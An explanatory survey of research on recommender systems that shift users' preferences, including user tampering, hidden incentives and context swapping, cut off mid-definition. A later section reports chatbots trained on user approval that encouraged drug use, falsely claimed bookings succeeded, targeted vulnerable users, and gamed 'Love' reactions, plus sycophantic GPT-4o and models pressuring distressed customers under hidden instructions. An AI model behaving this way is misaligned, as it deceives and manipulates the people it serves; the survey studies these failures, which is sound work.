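# Estimating and penalizing the preference shifts that recommender systems cause

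## How recommenders can change what people want

A recommender system is software that picks, from a very large stock of items, the few that a particular person sees. Recommenders fill the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X, the sidebar on YouTube, the rows of films on Netflix and the product suggestions on Amazon. People's tastes change partly because of what they see, although designers usually treat those tastes as fixed and build the system to match them. Someone who watches chess videos every evening for a month, for example, may end the month liking chess more. A recommender therefore has some influence over the preferences it is meant to serve, and a system trained to keep people active over a long period can sometimes score better by shifting those preferences than by satisfying them.

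In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed forecasting how a new recommender would shift users' preferences and training it to avoid shifts that look bad. They tested the idea only on simulated users.

### Slates, choices and engagement

At each step, the recommender shows the user a slate, which is a set of items such as a screenful of posts or a row of thumbnails. The user picks an item. The system records the slate and the choice, then uses that record to help select the next slate.

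Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, describe a feedback loop in which what people engage with changes what the system shows them, which may change what they think, which changes what they engage with next. The algorithm determines only the first of these steps, and the others depend on human psychology and everything else in a person's life. Researchers have found some evidence for each step, though the effects tend to be small. They have also measured these effects in such different ways that the results do not yet demonstrate the whole loop.

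To train a recommender, its designers need a number to maximize. A company's real goals, such as revenue or loyal users, are of little use because nobody can trace them to one post shown to one person, so designers use engagement instead. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) defines engagement as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions. Every recommended item yields such a score almost at once. YouTube optimized clicks until 2012, which led to clickbait thumbnails, and now optimizes expected watch time. Facebook uses a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments.

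Twitter published its formula in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* explains that models predict the probability of each kind of action, and the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. The company, now called X, released the code of its current feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*. A large neural network now makes the predictions, but X still describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

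People may engage heavily with content they would not ask for. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a randomized experiment in which Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement ranking selected for them. From here on, "preferences" means whatever drives a person's choices at a given moment, which may differ from what they would endorse on reflection.

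### Policies and horizons

A recommender's policy is the rule that turns a history of slates and choices into the next slate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of Carroll's co-authors, said in a World Economic Forum podcast that, for the algorithm, each person is just a click history, perhaps the last hundred or thousand interactions.

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a good policy from experience. The designer supplies a reward, here engagement, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The system then learns, in the definition that Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives, a policy that maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards:

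r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If γ is 0, only the next response counts, and the optimization is myopic. If γ is close to 1, responses many steps away count almost as much as the next one, and the optimization is long-horizon.

A user's preferences can change over time, so Carroll and colleagues represent them at each step t as a vector u, a list of numbers. They describe each item by a vector x of the same length. The item's value to the user is the dot product u · x, the sum of the products of matching entries. The platform never observes u and has to infer it from the slates of items it showed and the choices the user made.

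Suppose a viewer's preferences for cooking and politics are u = (0.6, 0.4). A cooking video is x = (1, 0) and a political video is x = (0, 1), so the viewer values them at 0.6 and 0.4. The recommender shows one video at a time, and the viewer watches it. Each political video raises the viewer's taste for politics by 0.2, up to a maximum of 1, while cooking videos don't change the viewer's preferences.

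| Value at step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooking | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Always politics | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

A myopic policy shows cooking every time, because its reward of 0.6 is higher than the 0.4 for politics and the viewer's tastes never change. A policy that maximizes the five-step total shows politics from the start, accepting a slightly lower reward now to make the viewer more rewarding later. With γ = 0.5, the later gains are discounted too heavily to make up for that initial loss, so cooking again has the higher total, about 1.16 to 1.09. The viewer is the same in all three cases, and only the weight the designer gives to future rewards changes.

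A myopic recommender can still do harm. If cooking videos also made the viewer keener on cooking, the myopic policy would narrow the viewer's tastes even though its objective doesn't reward the change. Carroll and colleagues point to several earlier simulations in which myopic recommenders shifted users' preferences in systematic and undesirable ways. Long-horizon training adds an incentive, because policies that shift preferences in profitable directions now score higher and training selects for them.

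Platforms have increasingly been optimizing recommendations for longer-term outcomes. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes this shift at Pinterest, where the ideal objective is a discounted sum of rewards for the user's return visits. The expected value of that sum depends on how the user responds to recommendations, so in principle a policy scores higher if it changes the user in a way that produces more return visits. The Pinterest team considers full reinforcement learning hard to run in production, so it instead rewards behavior within or shortly after a session that tends to precede a return, such as saving pins or exploring related ones in depth. These rewards now help rank the home feed, related pins, search and notifications.

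### Why the score ignores the change

In the table, the system scores each political video by the viewer's tastes at the time of watching, which the earlier videos have already changed. By the viewer's original tastes, the same five videos are worth 0.4 each, or 2.0 in total, compared with 3.0 for the cooking videos. The engagement total doesn't show this difference because it adds up u · x using the current u for each video.

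Carroll and colleagues call engagement metrics "preference-change-agnostic". A system could completely change a person's tastes and still score well, so long as the person kept clicking. Some tastes are also easier to serve than others. The platform may have more content for them, or they may generate more engagement because they are stronger.

People learn to like jazz, or tire of a game, and are often glad of it, so a recommender need not keep their tastes fixed. The objection is only that an engagement objective assigns zero value to every change of preference, good or bad, and nobody chose that value because they thought it was right.

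### Russell's claim

Much of this work was prompted by a worry in Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell writes that the way to maximize clicks "is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than to show people what they like. Even a perfect recommender with one slot to fill will fail about half the time for a person who wants cooking on some days and politics on others, with no visible pattern, but it will rarely fail for someone who nearly always wants politics. Russell adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, and on that basis blames these algorithms for a good part of recent political extremism.

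Recommenders can change what people want without anyone intending it. In the podcast, Russell calls the effect a by-product and gives the platforms some benefit of the doubt. He is also more careful there about the evidence, saying that the algorithms have learned to manipulate people "at least according to the mathematical models that we built." He adds that the companies hold the data that could settle the question, and that what outsiders have analyzed is suggestive but not conclusive.

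In April 2021 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change users' preferences but doubted that existing ones did. It argued that changing people is hard, so any gain from doing so should be lost in the noise or be negligible compared with the much larger gain from matching the tastes people already have.

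The cooking example shows that this objection depends on the size of the drift. With a drift of 0.2 per video, politics catches up with cooking after three videos. With a drift of 0.002, which may still be too high, it takes about two hundred. A learning system would have to look that far ahead and also detect a tiny effect in erratic behavior. But Russell notes that heavy users have hundreds of interactions a day, so a horizon of two hundred is not absurd. The claim that long-horizon training creates the incentive seems solid. Whether deployed systems act on it is an empirical question that the simulations cannot answer.

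### Three ways for engagement to rise

Suppose a platform introduces a new recommender and average engagement goes up. That alone is poor evidence that anyone's preferences have changed.

A recommender that gets better at predicting what people like can appear to have changed their tastes. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) models a temporary campaign that pushes one category of content into people's feeds. In the model, engagement can stay higher after the campaign ends because the recommender has learned from people's responses to the campaign, and its later choices are closer to the preferences they had all along.

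An apparent shift in preferences may also come from a change in the audience. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of an outlet whose inflammatory content attracts people with extreme views and drives moderates away. If half of a service's users click on 80 percent of what they see and the other half on 40 percent, the average is 60 percent. If the second half leaves, the average rises to 80 percent, though no individual has changed. Ranking can also keep users from leaving. Cunningham, in *Ranking by Engagement*, reports that in experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently keep using a service at higher rates than people with chronological ones, so the two groups can come to differ in who remains as well as in how they behave.

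A preference shift occurs only when the same people come to want different things. Krueger and colleagues distinguish this from a change in the audience. They mention exposure to fake news as a possible cause, because seeing a fake story makes it seem more accurate later, and so presumably more interesting.

It can be hard to distinguish a change in someone's preferences from a change in what they know. The forum post gives the example of someone who discovers a new YouTube channel and will probably click on its later videos. Their underlying tastes may not have changed, because they may simply have learned that the channel exists. The vector u describes how much a person values items at the moment, and a rise in one of its entries could reflect new information as easily as a new taste. Carroll and colleagues allow for this by treating preferences as one part of a larger internal state, which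 also includes beliefs and anything else that governs later behavior, but their method does not explicitly model the rest of that state.

### The proposal, and where its knowledge comes from

Carroll and colleagues want designers to do three things before a new recommender reaches the public.

1. Estimate the shift. Train a neural network on logged slates and choices to predict users' next preferences and choices, then let the new recommender interact with these simulated users and watch where their preferences go.
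2. Judge the shift. Compare it with a "safe shift", a course of change that the designer trusts. One candidate is the change that people would undergo with a recommender that picks slates at random.
3. Train against it. Add terms to the engagement objective that score the chosen items by the preferences the user would have had on the safe course.

In the cooking example, the crudest safe course is for the user's tastes not to change at all. When the score by original tastes is added to the engagement score, cooking gets 3.0 + 3.0 = 6.0 and politics gets 3.8 + 2.0 = 5.8, so the long-horizon policy goes back to cooking. However, no list of safe courses will be complete, so the method also penalizes shifts that would have been harmless or beneficial.

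Other researchers have tried to remove the system's incentive to influence users, for instance by keeping it myopic, which avoids having to specify which preference shifts are bad. Carroll and colleagues' proposal requires forecasting these shifts, and therefore knowing how people change. Before 2022, that knowledge came from three sources.

Some researchers analyzed static logs that platforms or auditors had already collected. These logs record real users, but only under the recommenders that were running at the time. A new recommender may change users in ways that the logs don't show.

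Other researchers built simulators and wrote the rules for how people change by hand. A simulator can test any recommender without putting anyone at risk, but the results depend on those rules. In the news simulator of Krueger and colleagues, a user's interest in a topic always rises after the system puts it in the top position. They stress that they built this drift in interests into the simulator, and they use it to test which training methods make the drift larger.

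Experiments on real users give the best evidence of cause and effect. But they expose people to the recommender, which is a problem if the experiment is meant to find out whether that exposure is safe.

Carroll and colleagues see their method as an improvement on the hand-written simulator. It can still test a recommender that nobody has deployed, but it learns how preferences change from logs instead of assuming the rules. The designer must still specify how preferences turn into choices, since otherwise the clicks would provide too little information about u. The logs must also come from recommenders varied enough to give the network some basis for predicting what a new one would do.

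The researchers couldn't directly observe real people's preferences to check the method's forecasts, so they tested it on simulated users whose preferences changed according to rules adapted from an economic theory of how people choose their preferences. They trained the network only on the slates these users saw and the choices they made, then compared its forecasts with the preferences programmed into the simulation.

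## User tampering: how a recommender learns to change its users

In the cooking example, the long-horizon policy got less engagement at first but more later, because it had changed the viewer's tastes. Both the drift in tastes and the policies to compare were specified in advance. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021; published 2023) asked whether an ordinary learning algorithm would find such a policy from clicks alone. They define user tampering as a recommender manipulating a person's opinions, preferences or beliefs through its recommendations, as part of a policy for raising long-term engagement. They use a causal diagram to locate the incentive for tampering and a simulation, with no real users, to show a recommender acting on it.

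### The variable missing from the record

At each step t, the recommender takes an action Aₜ, which is to recommend an article, based on a state Sₜ. The state must include some record of how recent recommendations performed, such as clicks per category over the last hour or day. It may also include the time of day or what the user's friends have been reading. The user's response then produces a new state, Sₜ₊₁. The reward Rₜ is calculated by comparing the two states. If the click count has gone up by one, the user clicked the article.

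In a causal influence diagram, these variables are nodes and their dependencies are arrows. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow from X to Y means the probabilities of Y's values depend on X. A dashed arrow into a decision marks information the system has when it decides. With only these three kinds of variable, the diagram has a dashed arrow from Sₜ to Aₜ, solid arrows from Sₜ and Aₜ to Sₜ₊₁, and solid arrows from Sₜ and Sₜ₊₁ to Rₜ.

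Evans and Kasirzadeh use two students, Alice and Bob, to show that this diagram leaves something out. Both have just joined a media platform, seen the same three articles about student politics, and clicked on all three, so the recommender has the same state for both. Alice follows politics, while Bob clicked because his friends appeared in the cover photos. If the next article is about federal politics, Alice is more likely than Bob to click on it. The state and action are the same for both students, but the probabilities for the next state differ, so those probabilities must also depend on something outside the state.

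Evans and Kasirzadeh add a hidden variable θₜ, which stands for the user's preferences, opinions and interests at step t. This is close to what Carroll and colleagues call the internal state. An arrow runs from θₜ to Sₜ₊₁ because a person's interests affect whether they click. Another runs from Aₜ to θₜ₊₁ because what people read can change what interests them. The value of θ at one step can also depend on all its earlier values. Evans and Kasirzadeh claim only that θ depends on recommendations, and make no general claim about how, or how far, recommendations move it.

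### From a recommendation to a later reward

Some routes from action to reward are the ones a designer wants. In the shortest, the recommender shows an article, the state records a click and the click earns a reward:

Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁ → Rₜ

The hidden variable opens another route:

Aₜ → θₜ₊₁ → Sₜ₊₂ → Rₜ₊₁

Here an article changes the user's interests, which affect the response to the next article, and that response produces the reward. Longer paths pass through θ at several steps before reaching a reward.

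A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the variable lies on a path from one of the system's decisions to one of its rewards. The system can then affect its expected reward by affecting that variable. Tom Everitt and colleagues, who introduced this property, also use the narrower idea of an instrumental goal, which requires that moving the variable in a particular direction would raise the expected reward. Suppose the viewer's taste for politics in the cooking example could never rise above 0.5. The path through the viewer's tastes would still exist, but the recommender would gain nothing by changing them, because political videos would never be worth as much as cooking videos at 0.6.

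Evans and Kasirzadeh build two definitions on these ideas:

- User tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect θ at one or more steps.
- A recommender *exploits* user tampering if and only if, in at least one state, its learned policy π chooses a different action from π′. Here π′ is the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on θ.

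Tampering is learnable if a sufficiently capable algorithm could increase its reward by changing users, even if no recommender actually does so. A particular algorithm may explore too little to detect the effect, or settle on a decent policy that doesn't tamper. Evans and Kasirzadeh avoided deep neural networks in their experiment because a network might have converged on a safe policy even where tampering earned more reward.

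Testing for exploitation is straightforward in a simulator, where a researcher can switch off the recommender's effect on users and train it again, but this is impossible with real people. The definition also covers harmless behavior. A recommender that spaces out cooking videos so that the viewer doesn't tire of them would act differently if viewers never tired of anything, so it too exploits user tampering in this sense. Deciding which influences are bad requires a separate judgment.

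### Why remedies for reward tampering don't carry over

Evans and Kasirzadeh describe user tampering as a form of transition tampering. The transition function gives the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, including the chance that a given article leads to a click, and manipulating a user changes that chance. The reward function is a fixed rule, such as one point per click, so a click from a polarized reader still earns one point. Evans and Kasirzadeh therefore argue that treating the user as the reward function gets the causal structure wrong, even though the user's response decides whether a recommendation earns a reward.

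Reward-function tampering requires a reward that depends on a parameter the system estimates as it operates. The parameter must also have an intended value that the system's actions don't affect. For example, a cleaning robot might learn from its owner what counts as a clean room. It tampers if it steers its estimate toward an easier standard than the owner meant.

Remedies for this problem rely on a condition that Everitt and colleagues call privacy, which forbids any direct arrow from the parameter at one step to the state at the next. In a recommender, that arrow runs from θₜ to Sₜ₊₁. Removing it would stop people's interests from affecting the record of their clicks, which the recommender needs to plan ahead. There is also no untouched value of θ to protect, because the recommendations help to set it.

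Evans and Kasirzadeh see only two ways to keep a recommender from learning to tamper with its users. A platform could reward something other than observable engagement, but they think no commercial platform will do this. Or it could stop optimizing across time, but that removes the reason for using reinforcement learning. They conclude that a media recommender built solely with reinforcement learning is either unsafe or almost certainly commercially unviable.

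That conclusion is stronger than the argument supports. Learnable tampering does harm only if a system exploits it and changes people for the worse. The argument also leaves out designs that keep engagement in the objective but discourage influence on users, such as Carroll and colleagues' penalty or an objective that ignores the path through θ.

### The simulation

The simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, one article at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. In this simulation θ consists of three numbers, the user's chances of clicking on an article from each source. Five users make up the training population:

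| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Opposing content polarizes these users. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10 (1.055 on average). Seeing a left-wing article has the same effect on a right-wing user's chance of clicking on right-wing articles. Nothing else changes anyone's θ. The rule is loosely based on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarization. An arbitrary cap of 0.75 on click probabilities prevents any user from ending up clicking on everything from their own side.

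The recommender never observes these probabilities, or which user it has. Its state consists of six counts: how many articles it has shown from each source, and how many of those the user clicked on. That makes about 1.9 million possible states, few enough for tabular Q-learning. This algorithm keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, which yields reward r and leads to state s′, it updates the estimate:

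Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available next, and α sets the size of the correction. The discount factor γ is 0.999. The experiment uses tabular Q-learning because, unlike deep Q-learning, it provably converges toward the optimal policy, so it should learn to tamper if tampering increased cumulative reward.

After training, Evans and Kasirzadeh ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each user. With left-wing users, the policy tried out centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the episode, and the responses revealed what kind of user it had. For roughly the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on. For the remaining half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the users were now more likely to click on. Right-wing users got the reverse. Showing a left-wing user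 a run of right-wing articles would make no sense without the drift in preferences, so Evans and Kasirzadeh interpret the pattern as exploitation.

The centrist user had no opposing side, and under the rule the recommender could not change this user's θ. The policy therefore had no polarizing phase and recommended articles in proportion to the user's initial preferences.

The trained policy went through the same three phases with four users it had not been trained on: one extremely left-wing, one extremely right-wing, and two who leaned to one side but disliked centrist content most. It had therefore learned to infer from clicks which way a person leaned and then show the articles that would push them further that way, rather than just memorizing the five training users.

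### When the early loss pays back

The polarization rule is simple enough to check by hand for the strong-left user. If the recommender already knows the user's type and every opposing article has the average effect of 1.055, showing a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one immediately loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 expected clicks. It also raises the expected clicks from each later left-wing article by 0.4 × 0.055 = 0.022, so total expected clicks increase only if at least 14 left-wing articles follow. A recommender planning over 14 steps or fewer would therefore not show this user right-wing articles.

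Over 30 steps, the best plan is to show 11 right-wing articles and then 19 left-wing ones. After the first 11, the expected total is 1.1 clicks, compared with 4.4 from showing only left-wing articles. By then the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article has risen from 0.40 to about 0.72, so the best plan gains about 0.32 clicks per step on the left-wing-only plan and is ahead by step 22. Its expected total after 30 steps is about 14.8 clicks, compared with 12.0.

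In the experiment, the recommender first had to infer what kind of user it had, which left less time to benefit. In the table below, "profiling" means recommending four left-wing and four centrist articles.

| Schedule for the strong-left user | Expected clicks |
|---|---|
| 30 left-wing | 12.0 |
| 11 right-wing, then 19 left-wing | 14.8 |
| 8 profiling, then 22 left-wing | 10.8 |
| 8 profiling, 7 right-wing, 15 left-wing | 11.4 |
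| 10 random, then 20 left-wing | 11.7 |

After eight steps of profiling, the best number of right-wing articles to show is six or seven, which matches the quarter of an episode that the trained policy spent on them. The gain is only about 6 percent over profiling the user and then leaving their opinions alone.

### How much the result depends on the rules

Evans and Kasirzadeh wrote the polarization rule themselves and describe it as a significant simplification. The experiment shows that a standard algorithm will find and use such an effect if one exists. It provides no evidence that real users respond this way, or that the effect is close to 5.5 percent per article. If the effect were 0.5 percent, the recommender would have to follow an opposing article with about 150 left-wing articles to make up for the reward it lost by showing the opposing one to the strong-left user.

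The simulated users also never leave, however many unwelcome articles they see. If each right-wing article instead gave the strong-left user a 2 percent chance of quitting for good, the most that a recommender could gain from polarizing this user would fall from 2.8 clicks to about 0.3. Sparr's 2022 master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, builds on this simulation by letting users leave and letting content either attract or repel them. Sparr studies deliberate manipulation, where the operator writes the influence into the reward, and doesn't set out to prove that anyone is doing this now.

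Another reason for caution is that a crude policy earned about as much as the trained one. It recommended at random for the first third of the episode, then kept to whichever source had the best record so far. Evans and Kasirzadeh think this makes the safety problem worse, because training kept converging on the tampering policy even though alternatives did nearly as well. The result could also be good news, since a designer who ruled out tampering might lose very little engagement.

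The baseline is an imperfect comparison because it polarizes people too. About a third of its random articles come from the opposing side. By the same arithmetic as before, its expected clicks from the strong-left user (last row of the table) are up to 11.7, but only 10.0 if opposing articles have no effect. A fairer comparison is with a policy that profiles the user and then avoids opposing content. Compared with tampering, that policy loses the 6 percent of clicks given above. This is a small loss for a strong safeguard, but it might seem large to a company that celebrates gains of 1 percent.

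### Language models trained on user feedback

Chatbots can also learn from their users' reactions, and they can influence people in more ways than a feed can. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to earn approval from simulated users. Micah Carroll, a joint first author, was also lead author on the preference-shift proposal.

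They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used another language model to play the users and rate the replies. In each round they collected conversations with the latest chatbot, labeled the especially well-rated and badly rated ones, and trained on those labels. They did this in four settings:

- In therapy-talk, users describe a temptation such as drug use, and some of them reward encouragement.
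- In booking-assistance, the booking tool fails, but the user can't see that it has failed.
- In action-advice, users are unsure whether to try something harmful, and if they do it they enjoy it and rate later replies more highly.
- In political-questions, users reward agreement.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in all four. The chatbot encouraged violence and drug use, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. When a booking failed, it falsely reported success or tried to talk the person out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also became more harmful after the same kind of training.

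Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging their drug habit. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-talk experiment with only a small share of "gameable" users, whose approval the chatbot could win by harmful means. Even when these were 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This targeting resembles the profiling phase in the political simulation, and it makes the harm hard to see in an average across users. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2 percent gameable users scored no worse than the original model.

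The safeguards tested had mixed results. Adding safety data, up to three quarters of the training set, reduced the harm only a little but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped more. In booking-assistance, though, the filter stopped the false reports of success, and the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead.

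Much of this falls outside Evans and Kasirzadeh's definition. Therapy-talk lasts for a single exchange, so the chatbot cannot change someone now and collect the reward later, and instead exploits a weakness that is already there. Action-advice comes closer, because the chatbot's first reply affects what the user does, and the result affects the user's later ratings. But its conversations last only two exchanges, and Williams and colleagues call the setup unrealistic. When they tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became too unstable to produce more harm than the short runs had. Their results show that optimizing for approval can produce targeted manipulation even with very short horizons, but provide little evidence about slow changes in what people want.

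A chatbot can also target vulnerable people without any such training. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models by recording which of two options each one recommended to a customer, then telling it in hidden instructions to promote the other. Twelve of the models used the customer's distress or money troubles to support the sale. The nine open models put this kind of pressure on a customer who said that money was extremely tight more often than on one who said that money was no issue, and the hidden instruction widened that gap by 10.4 percentage points. One model, GPT-6.1-sol, almost never followed the instruction. A deployed assistant that exploits a customer's worries therefore didn't necessarily learn to do so from training on user feedback.

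### Feedback from real users

Williams and colleagues did not run their experiments on real users, partly for ethical reasons. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) provides some evidence that real feedback can reward bad behavior. It includes a logged case of a user responding positively to replies that had broken the model's safety rules, though a single case doesn't show how common this is.

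*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a large live experiment at Meta. The researchers trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would get a heart, or "Love", reaction, which users give to about one message in a thousand. They then trained chatbots on that prediction together with scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested each chatbot on at least a million prompts. A moderate weight on the prediction raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7 percent but lowered the helpfulness score by 4 percent. With a heavier weight, the rate rose by 28 percent and the helpfulness score fell by 16 percent.

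The Meta chatbots became more cheerful, but they also began to say goodbye too soon. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The share of replies with that word rose from 0.72 percent to 2.8 percent in the heavily weighted version, which sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a confused user. This is a clear case of a system gaming real people's feedback. But Han and colleagues didn't measure changes in the people who reacted, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's preferences shifted.

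OpenAI ran into a similar problem in a deployed product. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said the changes had weakened its primary reward signal.

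Companies don't always give user reactions so much influence. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tuned its social chatbots for engagement over 15 versions. The best versions raised one measure of engagement by 19.4 percent in week-long tests. The main reward came from trained annotators' judgments, because data on user behavior stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. The team used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to select training examples. This approach reduces the pressure to game users' reactions but doesn't remove it, because the team still considered engagement when choosing which versions to release.

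OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That should help with flattery that people enjoy at first but later regret. But it also rewards the system over a longer horizon, and by Evans and Kasirzadeh's analysis, a system rewarded for how people feel later has more to gain from changing them now.

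## Removing the incentive instead of measuring the shift

A recommender has an incentive to change its users' preferences only if its training links each recommendation to the later clicks that change produces. Several researchers have tried to break that link while leaving users free to change their minds for their own reasons.

Krueger and colleagues made an early attempt in 2020. They use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. A recommender causes one when it changes what its users like or drives some of them away. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions makes collisions rarer in its own data. It becomes a problem when the designers wanted accurate predictions of people's tastes and the system raises its accuracy by making people easier to predict.

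### Hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues separate three conditions:

- An incentive is *present* if the behavior would improve the system's performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner, with enough capacity and training, would adopt the behavior more often than by chance. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

"Present" and "pursued" incentives roughly match what Evans and Kasirzadeh call learnable and exploited tampering. Whether an incentive is "revealed" depends on the training algorithm. If some types of user are easier to predict than others, a recommender could gain by driving away the harder ones, but a myopic algorithm doesn't account for how its choices affect which users turn up later. The incentive is then present but not revealed, and a designer might be content to leave it that way.

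To see whether myopia reliably hides an incentive, Krueger and colleagues built two tiny environments, which they call unit tests. One is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Reward now | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last step | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected last step | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the next reward by 1. Always cooperating therefore averages 0 per step, while always defecting averages −0.5. A myopic learner should still defect. If it mostly cooperates, it fails the test, because it is giving up immediate reward to improve its later situation, as a recommender does when it gives up immediate reward to change a user.

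The other test is a prediction task with two random targets that both average zero. The best prediction for each is zero, but predicting above 0.5 for one removes the variation in the other on the next step, which reduces later errors.

Ordinary myopic training passed both tests almost every time. Further experiments added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed, even though each learner was still myopic. The selection step favors learners that are doing well now, and this favors cooperation because a learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated a moment ago and is receiving the benefit.

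Myopic Q-learning could fail without any selection. In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in detail, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. The algorithm estimates the value of each action by averaging the rewards that followed it. While the learner mostly cooperates, an occasional random defection earns 0.5, so the estimated value of defection rises above that of cooperation and the learner switches. Repeated defections then earn −0.5 each, the average drops, and the learner switches back.

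In a larger set of 30 runs, this failure occurred in 10, a lower rate than three in five. It occurred only with a contrived start, in which the researchers gave the learner one artificial memory of a defection that earned −0.5 and set its first state to "cooperated". Without that start, the learner always learned to defect. The experiment shows that setting the discount factor to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behavior, but it gives little reason to expect Q-learning to fail this way in general.

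### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is to rotate N learners through N copies of the environment, moving each learner to the next copy after every step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its surroundings, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so doing so no longer gives the first learner an advantage over the others.

In the unit tests, this context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary training, and Q-learning passed every time. The main exception was a population of 10 with selection at every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

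The news simulator was harder. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Besides the built-in drift in interests, users return more often if they like the article in the top position. The recommender, a small neural network, learns to predict which article a user will click. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based selection for accuracy.

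Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests drift faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

Some of this shift could come from accuracy, since an accurate recommender shows people their favorite topics more often. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared learners at the same accuracy. Selection produced extra shift only above 60 percent accuracy, and below that it produced less shift than ordinary training did. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong learners can respond to the incentive.

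Context swapping made no significant difference to the shift under selection, and without selection it mainly slowed learning. The copies of the environment start with the same users but diverge as different learners act on them, so a learner that switches copies encounters users with different tastes. The method requires the copies to stay interchangeable, but they become less so when recommenders change their users.

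### Influence relative to doing nothing

Hiding an incentive does not explain which objectives create one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and one fixed reward function. The dynamic-reward version adds the person's internal state θ, and each value of θ has its own reward function R_θ. An action a can change both the outside world s and the person's state θ, and T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that they become s′ and θ′.

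The same recommendation can therefore be worth a lot to someone today and nothing to the same person next year, and the process doesn't settle which valuation should count. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which builds on this work, describes alignment as underdetermined until someone makes that choice. An engagement objective makes it by default, using the person's current reward function at each step:

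R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …

Carroll and colleagues call this sum the real-time reward. They define influence by comparison with an inaction policy, π_noop, which always does nothing. A policy π influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the different courses θ can take over the horizon H:

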